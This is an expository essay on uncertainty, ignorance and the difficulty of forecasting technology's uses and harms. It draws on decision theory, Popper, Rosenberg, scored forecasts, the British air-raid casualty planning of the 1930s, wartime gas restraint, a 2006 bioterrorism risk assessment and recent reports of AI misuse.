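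According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experimenters have found Ellsberg's pattern in many subjects, but some experiments suggest it is rarer than people used to think. The encyclopedia also describes another explanation for the pattern, from Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers you a bet with hidden odds probably knows something you don't, so people may avoid such bets out of habit, even when nobody has rigged the urn. If so, people are applying a sensible habit where it doesn't fit, and sets of probabilities aren't needed to explain their choices.

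### Outcomes nobody has listed

The three possible colours in Ellsberg's urn are known in advance. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, the possible outcomes can't be listed. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and you have to decide how confident to be that the next object will be more toothpaste.

A probability distribution needs such a list, because it divides a total of 1 among separate outcomes. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on AI risk, compare this with testing a drug. A new drug may damage the liver, and doctors don't yet know how often, but they know what liver damage is and how to test for it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting systems that make such harms countable. For frontier AI, Carpenter and colleagues argue,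 analysts have not yet imagined many of the relevant events. (They propose to shrink the gap by writing scenarios.)

Adding "something else" to a list of possible harms makes the list complete, but it is hard to know how much weight to give that entry. Suppose you list five possible harms of a new technology, add "something else", and weight all six entries equally. "Something else" gets 1/6. If a colleague splits your five harms into ten more specific ones, it gets 1/11, although neither of you has learned anything about the technology.

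The same problem can arise even when everyone agrees on the range of possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Chandler that uses a quantity and its inverse. For example, suppose you know only that a new microbe takes between 1 and 10 hours to double in number. If you spread your credence evenly over the doubling time, there is a 50% chance that it is under 5.5 hours. You could equally well describe the microbe by its growth rate, which is between 0.1 and 1 doublings an hour. If you spread your credence evenly over the growth rate, the chance of a doubling time under 5.5 hours is 91%.

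"Something else" has further drawbacks. You can't say how bad it would be, so you can't multiply its probability by its severity. Its probability is also hard to update. If dead fish appear downstream of a factory, you can estimate how likely that would be if the factory were leaking ammonia, but not how likely it would be given "something else". Past surprises help a little. If one in 50 earlier chemicals had turned out to cause a harm that nobody had listed, that would be a reason to assign some probability to an unlisted harm from the next one, though it wouldn't tell anyone what to look for.

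Several writers have named conditions like this, but they don't all mean the same thing. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, an article on nanotechnology, Hansson (2005) uses *great uncertainty* for situations in which people lack probabilities and may also not know what their options are, what could follow from them, which experts to trust, or how to value the results. This is broader than ignorance, since a person could foresee every outcome of a brain implant and still not know whether to welcome it. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King write of *radical uncertainty*, which Carpenter and colleagues describe as being unable to conceive of all the relevant events. Kay and King use the term more loosely, to cover vague questions and badly defined problems as well.

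Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, separates knowledge of probabilities from knowledge of outcomes and gets four conditions:

| | Outcomes clear | Outcomes unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities well grounded** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Probabilities poorly grounded** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Stirling's *ambiguity* is the unfamiliar entry. People may agree that a genetically modified crop will spread to neighbouring fields and disagree about whether that is a harm, and no further data on pollen would settle it. (Economists, confusingly, call Ellsberg's black balls "ambiguous". In this table they belong under uncertainty.)

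The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson write about *unawareness*, which describes a person, not a situation. One engineer may be unaware of a fault that another has known about for years. They also discuss people who know that they are probably unaware of something, and how credences should change when a new possibility comes to light. One proposal is that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. Say a doctor gives flu 60%, a cold 30% and something else 10%, and then hears of a new virus. On this proposal, flu stays twice as likely as a cold. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this isn't a sound general rule. If the doctor suspected flu because of a positive test, and the new virus also triggers that test, then the probability of flu should fall by a larger proportion than that of a cold.

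### The Bayesian objection

Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who developed the modern theory of credence between the 1920s and the 1950s, would not have accepted uncertainty as a condition separate from risk. On their view, anyone whose choices are coherent has a probability for every event, even if they never state it. Ramsey observed that people bet all their lives. Someone who walks to the station, for example, is betting that a train will run. A research council also bets when it funds or rejects an experiment.

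The argument begins with two tickets, one that pays £1 if an army uses a certain weapon and one that pays £1 if it doesn't. Your price for each ticket is the amount at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell it. If your prices are 70p and 50p, a bookmaker can sell you both tickets for £1.20. Exactly one will pay, so you lose 20p whatever happens. If your prices are 30p and 50p, the bookmaker can buy both tickets from you for 80p, and you lose 20p again because you will owe £1. You avoid a certain loss only if the prices add up to £1. Similar bets show that the price of a ticket on "gas or germs, but not both" must equal the price of "gas but not germs" plus the price of "germs but not gas". Prices that protect you from a certain loss therefore obey the rules of probability, and the natural conclusion is that they are your credences.

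Savage showed, without relying on a bookmaker, that if a person can rank all their options and the rankings satisfy certain axioms, then the person chooses as though weighting each outcome by a probability, and only one set of probabilities will fit. Under one of these axioms, the *sure-thing principle*, a case in which two options give the same result should not affect the choice between them. In Ellsberg's urn, a yellow ball pays nothing under both I and II, and £100 under both III and IV. Yellow should therefore not affect either choice, so anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV.

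Breaking this principle can cost money. Bets I and IV together pay exactly one prize whatever the colour of the ball, and so do bets II and III. Someone who starts with II and III, pays a penny to swap II for I, and pays another to swap III for IV has spent twopence and will still win exactly one prize. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that people can also remove the unknown odds by tossing a coin and betting on black if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. Their chance of winning is then half of b plus half of y, which is 1/3 for every possible urn, the same as for red.

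On this view, a roulette wheel and the 1937 bet on gas differ only in how far people agree about the odds. Knight conceded something similar, writing that when a person faces only a single case, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how they act. Someone who has to bet on a draw from an urn of red and black balls, knowing nothing about the mix, must act as if the chances were equal.

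### What coherence leaves out

The betting argument tests whether a person's credences are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate. In 1937, one adviser could have given gas a 95% chance and another 5%, and no bookmaker could have exploited either of them, provided the first put 5% on its not happening and the second put 95%. Bayesians know this, and Savage's theory covers only what a coherent person's choices reveal. But a regulator who asks for the probability of a catastrophe usually wants to know what the evidence supports, which coherence alone can't establish.

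The argument also assumes that you have a single price at which you would either buy or sell, but you might have two. Suppose you would pay at most 10p for the ticket on the weapon's use and would sell it for no less than 60p. You would then buy the opposite ticket for at most 40p and sell it for at least 90p. A bookmaker who sells you both tickets collects 50p and pays out £1, and one who buys both from you pays £1.50 to get £1 back. Nobody can force a loss on you, even though you have no single credence and decline every bet between 10p and 60p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person with a precise credence can't decline both sides of a bet, because at any odds at least one side will look acceptable.

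Declining is itself a choice, as a Bayesian may point out, and everybody has to choose in the end. But a choice reveals less than a stated probability. If an experiment would bring one unit of benefit and a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, a council that approves the experiment behaves as if the chance of disaster were below about 1 in 1,000, which could mean 1 in 2,000 or 1 in a billion. Being undecided also differs from being indifferent. An extra £10 a year should settle a choice between two jobs if you are indifferent between them, but probably won't if you are undecided.

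Elga raises a harder problem for people who use sets of probabilities. Suppose you are offered bet A, which loses £10 if a claim is true and wins £15 if it is false. Whether or not you take it, you are then offered bet B, which wins £15 if the claim is true and loses £10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of £5. For someone with a single credence p in the claim, bet A is worth taking if p is at most 0.6, and bet B if p is at least 0.4, so they always accept at least one. Someone whose credences range from 0.1 to 0.8 might turn down both and miss the guaranteed £5. If they know about both bets in advance, they can treat them as a package, which is worth taking on every probability in their set. But Elga argues that no good rule makes them do this without letting earlier bets affect later ones in odd ways, and philosophers still disagree about whether such a rule exists.

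Hansson objects to the Bayesian ideal on more practical grounds. Nobody can keep track of a probability for every statement, so people treat much of what they believe as certain until they have a reason not to. An engineer redesigning one part of a machine takes the other parts for granted. In Hansson's example, you check a revolver and conclude that it is empty. If somebody then points it at your head and asks to pull the trigger, you would say no, and it would be reasonable to go back to talking about the probability that it is loaded.

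### The evidence behind a credence

The two views are largely compatible. Bayesians are right that a person can always state a credence, even for "something else", and that stating one helps to expose contradictions, but, as their critics point out, two equal credences can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Keynes called this amount the *weight* of the evidence in 1921. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he explained that new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but either way it gives us a more substantial basis for that conclusion.

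Bayesians can represent much of this difference. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and another has never been tossed. If you began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, your credence in heads is 0.5 for both. If each coin then lands heads, your credence rises to about 0.505 for the first and 0.67 for the second. The new toss changes the second credence more because there was less evidence behind it.

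A well-grounded probability can still change sharply with new evidence. The estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth was well grounded throughout, yet a few days of new observations cut it almost to zero. The width of a range of probabilities also doesn't measure how little evidence there is. If two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other, the range can be wide even though there is plenty of testimony.

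Keynes was unsure that weight had much practical importance, and found it hard to say when a person should stop gathering evidence and act. Weight matters more when there is still time to learn. Suppose a research council puts a 1% chance on serious harm from each of two experiments. One figure comes from thousands of similar trials, and the other is a guess about an organism that nobody has made. If the council had to decide today, it might have good reason to treat the two experiments alike. But if it can wait a year, it should spend its money studying the organism, because a few dozen more ordinary trials would hardly change the first figure.

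## Why the uses of a new technology are hard to foresee

The research council in that example can learn about its organism by paying for experiments, but it can't run an experiment to find out what people will do with discoveries nobody has made yet. Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, thought this limit was a matter of logic and that better methods would never remove it.

### Popper's argument

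Popper's target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was *historicism*, by which he meant the belief that history follows laws from which a scientist could predict its future course. Marx's prediction that capitalism would give way to socialism was a leading example. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps, of which three matter here:

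1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Rational or scientific methods cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

(The other two steps conclude that history can have no counterpart to theoretical physics, and that historicism collapses.)

Few people would dispute the first premise, but "strongly influences" is weaker than "determines", so some things can still be predicted. The number of 60-year-olds in Britain in 2050 depends mostly on people who are already adults, and no likely discovery will change it much. Popper accepted something like this. McDonough notes that Popper exempted some social predictions from his argument, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

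The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Popper's short defence of it was that we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow. He admitted that this was not a proof and offered a formal one elsewhere. Its conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, is that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

*Popper and the Course of History*, published in Mises Wire by a free-market institute, objects that the short defence is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge we don't have now, it doesn't follow that there will be any, just as a teacher can't show that you will fail some exam questions by pointing out that you don't know the answers you don't know. The article still predicts many surprises, but on the empirical ground that the past has been full of them. It also mentions the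 more familiar objection that some people in the early twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to make a set.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example from Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that the wheel has now been invented, because describing it is inventing it. MacIntyre limits the argument to radically new concepts. Jules Verne could write about flying machines because everybody already understood birds and machines.

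MacIntyre's argument doesn't apply to many of the technologies that worry people, because people have already conceived of them. Biologists can describe a mirror bacterium in some detail, for example, though nobody has made one. The argument doesn't address whether or when anyone will build such a technology.

MacIntyre adds an argument from mathematics that seems weaker. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement in a system rich enough for arithmetic, whether it has a proof. He infers that no computer program could predict which open problems mathematicians will solve in the next ten years. But Church's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every statement, while a forecaster only has to do better than chance on some of them.

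People can also predict that a discovery will happen without knowing its content. Astronomers know roughly how many large near-Earth asteroids they have yet to find, but not where they are. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in the periodic table to predict a metal with an atomic weight of about 68. Four years later a French chemist discovered gallium, whose atomic weight is just under 70.

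This kind of prediction would have helped Thomas Malthus, McDonough's example of Popper's point. Malthus expected population to outrun food and could not have known how later farmers would raise their yields. But a reasonable credence that somebody would find a way would have been enough to make him less confident in his forecast.

Popper's argument still holds for forecasts that depend on what a discovery turns out to be. A careful forecaster in 1890 could have expected deadlier bombs by 1950 but could not have listed radioactive fallout among their effects, because nobody discovered radioactivity until 1896. This is ignorance in the sense of the previous section, and expecting surprises in general doesn't remove it. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reaches a similarly qualified conclusion, that future knowledge is "in substantial measure" inscrutable to us.

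Popper also had a less ambitious argument, which is probably more useful. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, human society is neither isolated nor repetitive, so success in predicting eclipses gives no reason to expect success in predicting revolutions. The argument still allows for better forecasts where society is more stable, and some parts of social life are fairly stable for a decade or two.

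### Uses that inventors missed

Popper's argument no longer applies once somebody has made the discovery. But the economist Nathan Rosenberg (1996) argued in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that the uses of an invention often stay obscure even after it works. He thought "ignorance" was a better word than "uncertainty" for what people faced with the first lasers and computers, because they had no remotely informative probabilities for what would follow.

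Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for research on the laser, recalled that patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent it because light waves "had never been of any importance to communications". In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic one, which sent laser light through glass, could carry 40,000 in 1988.

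Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages between two points that no wire could connect, such as a ship and the shore. He thought his customers would be steamship companies, navies and newspapers. When somebody proposed public broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons, because only a preacher regularly addressed a mass audience.

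Bell Labs scientists invented the transistor in December 1947, and the company announced it the following summer. Rosenberg points out that *The New York Times* put the news on an inside page, in a column about radio. By his account, the column suggested only that the device might improve hearing aids.

Experts also misjudged the jet engine. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Piston engines weighed slightly over one pound per horsepower, so the idea looked hopeless. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower, so the committee's estimate was almost 40 times too high.

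Rosenberg tells this story alongside the others, but it is a different sort of mistake. The committee knew exactly what a jet engine would be for. It failed to foresee a capability, and the case therefore counts against Bostrom's suggestion that capabilities are easier to foresee than uses. (A German jet aircraft had already flown, in secret, in August 1939.)

### Where the uncertainty comes from

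New technologies usually start out primitive. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. Around 1949, Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, saw no large market for computers, and he was probably right about machines like ENIAC. But he failed to foresee how small, cheap and reliable computers would become. Rosenberg cites surveys in which about 80% of research and development spending went on improving existing products, so much of what determines a technology's uses happens after the first forecasts are made.

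Some inventions also have no obvious predecessor whose customers a forecaster could study. A forecaster asked about a better lamp can look at who buys lamps, but the laser came out of pure physics and replaced nothing in particular.

An invention may be of little use until another is developed. When physicists built the first lasers, optical fibre existed but could not yet carry telephone traffic. Bell's lawyers could have foreseen the laser's value to the company only by predicting better fibre and thinking of combining the two. Such combinations can take decades. Dynamos arrived in the early 1880s, but American factories did not show large gains in productivity from electric power until the 1920s, because engineers first had to develop suitable motors and owners had to redesign their buildings, which many sensibly put off until the old factory wore out.

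People also tend to picture a new technology as an addition to the old one. In the 1830s, they expected railways to bring traffic to the canals from places where the ground was too rough to dig a canal. People who had seen only a short track ending at a wharf would have found it hard to imagine a whole railway system with its own towns and timetables.

Inventors often have a narrow problem in mind. British engineers developed the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people regarded it only as a pump. It later powered textile mills, locomotives, ships and electrical generators. Uses in a distant industry are especially hard to anticipate. Rosenberg suggests that computers may have changed air travel as much as the aviation industry's own research did, through wing design, ticketing, pilot training and air traffic control. Airlines also use computers with weather satellites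 to choose fuel-saving routes. To foresee that use, a forecaster would have needed to follow three industries at once.

A use must also meet a need at a price people will pay. Concorde flew well but cost British and French taxpayers billions. Sony's Walkman, by contrast, combined existing batteries, magnetic tape and earphones. Its new idea was that people might want music while walking or jogging.

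Finally, the technologies that a new one competes with keep changing. Communication satellites had excellent prospects until fibre-optic cables took much of their business in the 1980s. Old technologies also improve. Some of the greatest advances in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, after iron steamships had appeared, and these advances reduced the crews the ships needed by two-thirds.

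Rosenberg adds that nobody knows how these sources of uncertainty are related. Existing equipment can confine an invention to a minor role in the old system, or it can make a new system possible. An engineer with a fault tree can allow for a flood that disables two pumps at once, but someone forecasting the uses of the laser in 1960 could not have listed the factors involved, let alone the connections between them.

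Rosenberg takes this as a reason to doubt that governments or investors can reliably pick winning technologies, according to a Stanford University News Service report of an earlier talk. His cases are mostly about commercial success, but a harmful use can also depend on later improvements and missing parts. It also depends on someone who wants to cause the harm or doesn't notice it.

### Are these just good stories?

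Rosenberg calls his evidence "anecdotal" but adds that he deliberately included many of the century's most important inventions. Luc Soete, an economist who commented on Rosenberg's paper, suspected that historians pay most attention to technologies whose effects surprised people. If so, their examples will make foresight look rarer than it was.

Some of the cases look weaker on inspection. Bell Labs soon changed its mind about the laser, and the patent that Townes and Arthur Schawlow received in 1960 is titled "Masers and Maser Communications System", so the inventors had seen the use that the lawyers missed. The *New York Times* column about the transistor, from 1 July 1948, described demonstrations in a radio, a telephone system and a television set, so Rosenberg's "nothing more" is wrong. Hearing aids were in fact among the transistor's first commercial uses.

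Rosenberg also treats Alexander Graham Bell as short-sighted because Bell's 1876 telephone patent called the invention an improvement in telegraphy. But a patent title is poor evidence of what an inventor expects. In 1878, Bell wrote to investors describing cables that would link homes, shops and factories to a central office, and wires that would connect the offices of different cities. That is a good description of the telephone network people used for most of the following century.

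In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected predictions people had made about the telephone's future. Studying the predictions about one technology guards against choosing only the funniest mistakes. He found some impressive early forecasts, and the best tended to come from people who understood both the equipment and the market. But Bell and his associates also had the chance to build what they had described, so their forecasts were accurate partly because they were carrying out their own plans.

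Some people expected the telephone to bring concerts and news into the home, and a company in Budapest sold such a service from 1893. Radio later took over most of that business, although Marconi had expected radio to be used like a telephone.

Pool's study shows that good forecasts existed, but decision-makers at the time would also have had to recognise them. David Sarnoff, a young immigrant with little formal education, saw that radio could bring music and news to every household. But most people who wanted an expert opinion on radio's future would have asked Marconi, who had invented it.

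### Scoring old forecasts

A fairer test is to score every entry in a list of forecasts made in advance. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright did this with 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. A panel of experts judged that fewer than half had arrived by 2000, though about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right. The list included home computers and many uses for lasers, such as communication, but also human hibernation lasting months or years.

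A forecaster's measured accuracy can depend as much on who grades the forecasts as on the forecasts themselves. In a 1999 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions about 2009, and he later graded 86% of them as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers who graded them for the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged only about four in ten to be true or mostly true. For the book's predictions about 2019, the volunteers' figure was about a quarter.

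Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti got a more encouraging result in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018). They assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and judged them quite accurate overall. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were markedly more accurate than those about technologies with physical effects, which fits Albright's finding about computers.

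These studies refute the idea that technology forecasting is hopeless. They are weaker evidence that people can predict how a technology will be used, because many of the scored forecasts describe capabilities, such as a device that will exist or a task that a machine will perform. A hit rate also covers only the developments the forecaster thought to include, so a list can be 80% correct and still omit the one that mattered most. This makes hit rates less useful for judging the risk of unforeseen harm.

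### What a trend line adds

Computing forecasts probably did well because progress in computing was unusually regular. For decades, engineers fitted more transistors onto each chip at a fairly steady rate, so forecasters could extend the trend and ask what a machine 100 times as powerful could do. Soete similarly contrasts chip design, which often follows a fairly straightforward path, with the trial and error of drug research. A steady trend can therefore remove some of the uncertainty that arises because the first versions of a technology are primitive. Watson would have judged the computer differently with a reliable chart of its future size and price.

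AI now has a trend of this kind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

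If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, a year multiplies the time horizon by

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10,

and 27 hours becomes about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. With a doubling time of five months instead, the answer would be about 140 hours. Either would be a large change, and a forecaster who ignored the trend would miss it.

Popper's distinction between trends and laws still applies. A law of physics holds wherever its conditions do, while a trend lasts only as long as its causes, which for AI include spending on chips and the supply of researchers. Even if METR's trend continues exactly, it measures only what models can do. A model that can complete seven weeks of programming could repair a hospital's software or break into it, and the trend would be the same either way.

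### GPT-2

OpenAI made an unusually explicit forecast of misuse in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company said it would withhold the full version for fear of misuse, including misleading news articles, online impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing messages. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

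Much of the list later came true with better models. OpenAI's threat reports from 2025 describe propagandists who used ChatGPT to write social media posts and scammers who used it to write messages to their victims.

Other kinds of misuse were not on the list. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The model helped break into networks, choose which files to take and decide how much to demand. That November, the company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool to attack about 30 targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, many of them altered photographs of real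 people.

GPT-2 could do none of this. It produced text and could not run a program or edit a photograph. OpenAI was forecasting the misuse of that model, so it would be unfair to judge the list as a failed forecast for 2026. But anyone who had used it as a guide to the dangers of language models in general would have prepared for harmful text and been surprised when models could break into computers. Rosenberg would have recognised the reasons. The first version was primitive, and developers had not yet built the software that lets a model operate a computer.

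*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report with contributors from OpenAI, warned a year before GPT-2 that AI could take over much of the labour of cyberattacks. A reader of that report could have listed automated extortion as a possible misuse in 2019, but would have found it much harder to guess that a criminal would do it with a programming assistant sold to the general public.

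## How people's responses upset forecasts of use

Forecasts of use can also fail when a technology is old and well understood, because people watch one another and change their plans. Burglars, generals and motorists often react to what they read and see, including forecasts, whereas astronomers' published estimates of the asteroid 2024 YR4's path had no effect on its course.

An adversary can move to an unprotected target. A burglar who notices a new alarm may try the house next door, so the street can have as many burglaries as before even though the alarm works.

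Defenders adapt too. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". British engineers demonstrated radar in 1935, and by late summer 1940 radar-guided fighters were shooting down so many German bombers that the Germans switched mainly to night raids.

A published warning can also prevent or provoke what it predicts. If the police expect a riot after a football match and persuade the pubs to close, there may be no riot, and nobody will know whether the forecast was wrong. In September 2021, British news outlets reported that a shortage of lorry drivers might leave some petrol stations empty. Motorists went out to fill their tanks in response, and stations across the country ran dry.

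Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show two ways a terrorist group's response could spoil a ranking of threats. Suppose analysts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the group learns the ranking. It might avoid the top two because defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they are probably too difficult. It would then choose the middle one, whichever attack that was, and the ranking would be wrong because the group had read it. A group with little idea of its own chances might instead choose whichever attack the analysts rated most likely to succeed, so a random ranking would be as accurate as an expert one.

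CTC Sentinel's *Danger Zone*, a 2025 review of terrorism risk methods, objects that attackers would have to know how the analysts had assigned probabilities. This is a fair objection to the example, since governments often keep such rankings secret. But the guards and barriers that a government pays for because of those rankings are much harder to hide.

### The air war that Britain expected

In the 1920s and 1930s, British officials had to decide how many hospital beds, ambulances and coffins an air war would require. In *The Expected Attack*, the official historian Richard Titmuss (1950) traced the casualty rate they used to the First World War. German aircraft had dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain and caused 4,820 casualties, 1,413 of them fatal. The average was about 16 casualties per ton, but in crowded London it was 121 in the two daylight raids and 52 in the 16 night raids.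 In 1924 the Air Staff, who planned for the Royal Air Force, decided to assume 50 casualties per ton in densely populated areas, a third of them fatal.

This multiplier rested on little evidence. According to Titmuss's next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, the 16 night raids caused 1,088 casualties, more than 40% of them in just two raids. The total included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt or killed in a rush to a shelter. The Air Staff also assumed that the Germans had dropped 21 tons in these raids, while another official history gave about 24.5. Excluding those two groups of casualties and using the larger tonnage cuts the ratio from 52 to 38 casualties per ton.

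Officials kept the multiplier at 50 while their estimates of the tonnage grew. The heaviest raid on London in the First World War had dropped three tons. In 1924 the planners expected 100 tons in the first 24 hours of a new war, and by 1937 they expected 644 tons a day, with perhaps 3,500 on the first. That year a government committee studying compensation assumed an attack lasting 60 days, with 600,000 people killed and 1,200,000 injured. Those totals correspond to about 600 tons a day:

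600 tons × 60 days × 50 casualties per ton = 1,800,000 casualties.

By then most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the estimate of 50 casualties per ton of bombs had come from. The Home Office considered mass burials because coffins would have required 20 million square feet of timber a month. In 1938, reports from the Spanish Civil War seemed to show that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona, and the department responsible for air raid precautions raised its estimate to 72 per ton. Figures for almost the whole war arrived about six months later and gave only 17 per ton. Titmuss could not tell from the files how anyone had interpreted them.

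About 60,000 British civilians died from enemy attack in all of the Second World War, a tenth of the number the committee had expected to die in two months. According to *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of the same history, each ton of high explosive dropped on a large city at night killed four or five people and injured 10 to 15.

People's responses explain part of the difference. Many Londoners left, and others spread out into shelters, so each bomb fell among fewer people. The forecast's fixed number of casualties per ton didn't allow for this. The Germans didn't begin their mass attack on London until September 1940, a year into the war, which gave the government more time to prepare. Their piloted aircraft also dropped less on London in the entire war than the 10,000 tons or so that planners had expected in the first fortnight.

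The switch to night raids explains less of the planners' error than it seems to, because they had based their estimate of casualties per ton on night raids. Daylight raids caused about 50% more casualties per ton. Much of the error came from ordinary mistakes, including a tiny sample, too little research on what bombs do, and an exaggerated view of the German air force. Nobody has a good way to divide the error between these mistakes and the public's response.

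Fear of enormous casualties was one reason the government planned evacuation and shelters. If officials had expected 60,000 deaths, they would probably have prepared less, and more people might have died. It would therefore be unfair to judge the forecast simply by comparing the 600,000 deaths it predicted with the 60,000 that occurred.

The planners were also wrong about what survivors would need. In 1938 a group of eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which implied three or four million cases within six months. The mass breakdown never happened. But by June 1941 about 2,250,000 people had lost their homes, at least temporarily, or about 35 for every civilian killed. The scale surprised the authorities, who had spent years worrying about panic and had given much less thought to housing people who were bombed out.

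### The gas that stayed in storage

Gas was a large part of what the public feared. In 1938 the air raid precautions department assumed that a quarter of the bomb load might be gas, and by the end of 1937 British factories had already made 19.5 million filters for gas masks. Yet neither Britain nor Germany used its stocks on the European battlefield. (The Nazis did murder enormous numbers of people with gas in the camps, and Japan used it against Chinese troops.)

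One explanation is deterrence. In May 1942 Churchill announced that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it against German cities. The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War* concludes that such threats, not morality, kept the weapons in storage. It notes that Churchill privately thought it absurd to raise morality when everybody had used gas in the previous war. Japan's use of gas in China fits this explanation, because Chinese forces had little ability to retaliate in kind.

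Other writers give more weight to a taboo. Bunk, a history website, attributes the ban's eventual success to moral argument, repeated treaties, lucky timing and a growing tradition of not using gas. The tradition can't explain much about 1939, since armies had used gas heavily only 21 years earlier. Still, leaders who feared condemnation at home or abroad had a reason to hold back even if they had no moral objection.

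There were practical reasons as well. Legro (2000) notes that Germany had not put many of its newest chemical agents into deliverable form when the war began, that it was short of raw materials, and that it was winning without gas. Gas can also contaminate ground that an army wants to cross, and it is less effective against troops with masks. British officials believed they were ahead of other European countries in preparing for gas, and Titmuss assumed that the enemy knew this. If the enemy did know, the forecast of gas attacks may have helped to make gas less attractive, though there is little evidence for that.

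Neither deterrence nor disapproval is enough by itself to explain why the two sides held back from using gas. Legro's earlier article, *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation* (1994), notes that people between the wars had singled out three methods as illegitimate: poison gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships, and bombing non-military targets. Both sides later sank merchant ships and bombed cities, although they expected retaliation and had condemned these methods. Legro attributes much of the difference between gas and the other two methods to military culture, meaning each armed service's beliefs about how it ought to fight. A military historian writing for HistoryNet admits to having no really satisfactory answer, after 25 years of teaching, to why Hitler did not use gas.

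The exact size of every gas stockpile in 1939 would have been a good guide to how much gas countries could use, but a poor guide to how much they would use. Their restraint was not certain to last, either. In July 1944 Churchill asked the chiefs of staff to consider gas attacks on Germany, and they advised against it.

### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by the number of deaths terrorists might cause with each. Its analysts adapted the event trees that engineers use for nuclear reactors. Their tree had 17 stages, some for terrorists' decisions and others for what the defenders did or detected.

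Experts supplied the chance of each outcome at each branch. They could give terrorists a 30% chance of choosing a certain type of target, just as a reactor tree gives a pump a fixed chance of failing. The analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path, then multiplied the result by the expected deaths.

DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the work, and the 2008 review was highly critical. The chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* points out that if scientists discovered that an agent was much deadlier than they had thought, the model would show more deaths per attack but no change in how often terrorists chose that agent. The committee wanted analysts to work out the probability of each choice from the attackers' aims and the defences those attackers could see, instead of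 asking experts to supply the probabilities at the start.

It also objected that DHS had scaled its results so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to 1. If better detection had cut the deaths from every agent by two-thirds, every published figure would have stayed the same, and a minister could not have told from those figures that the spending on detection had done any good.

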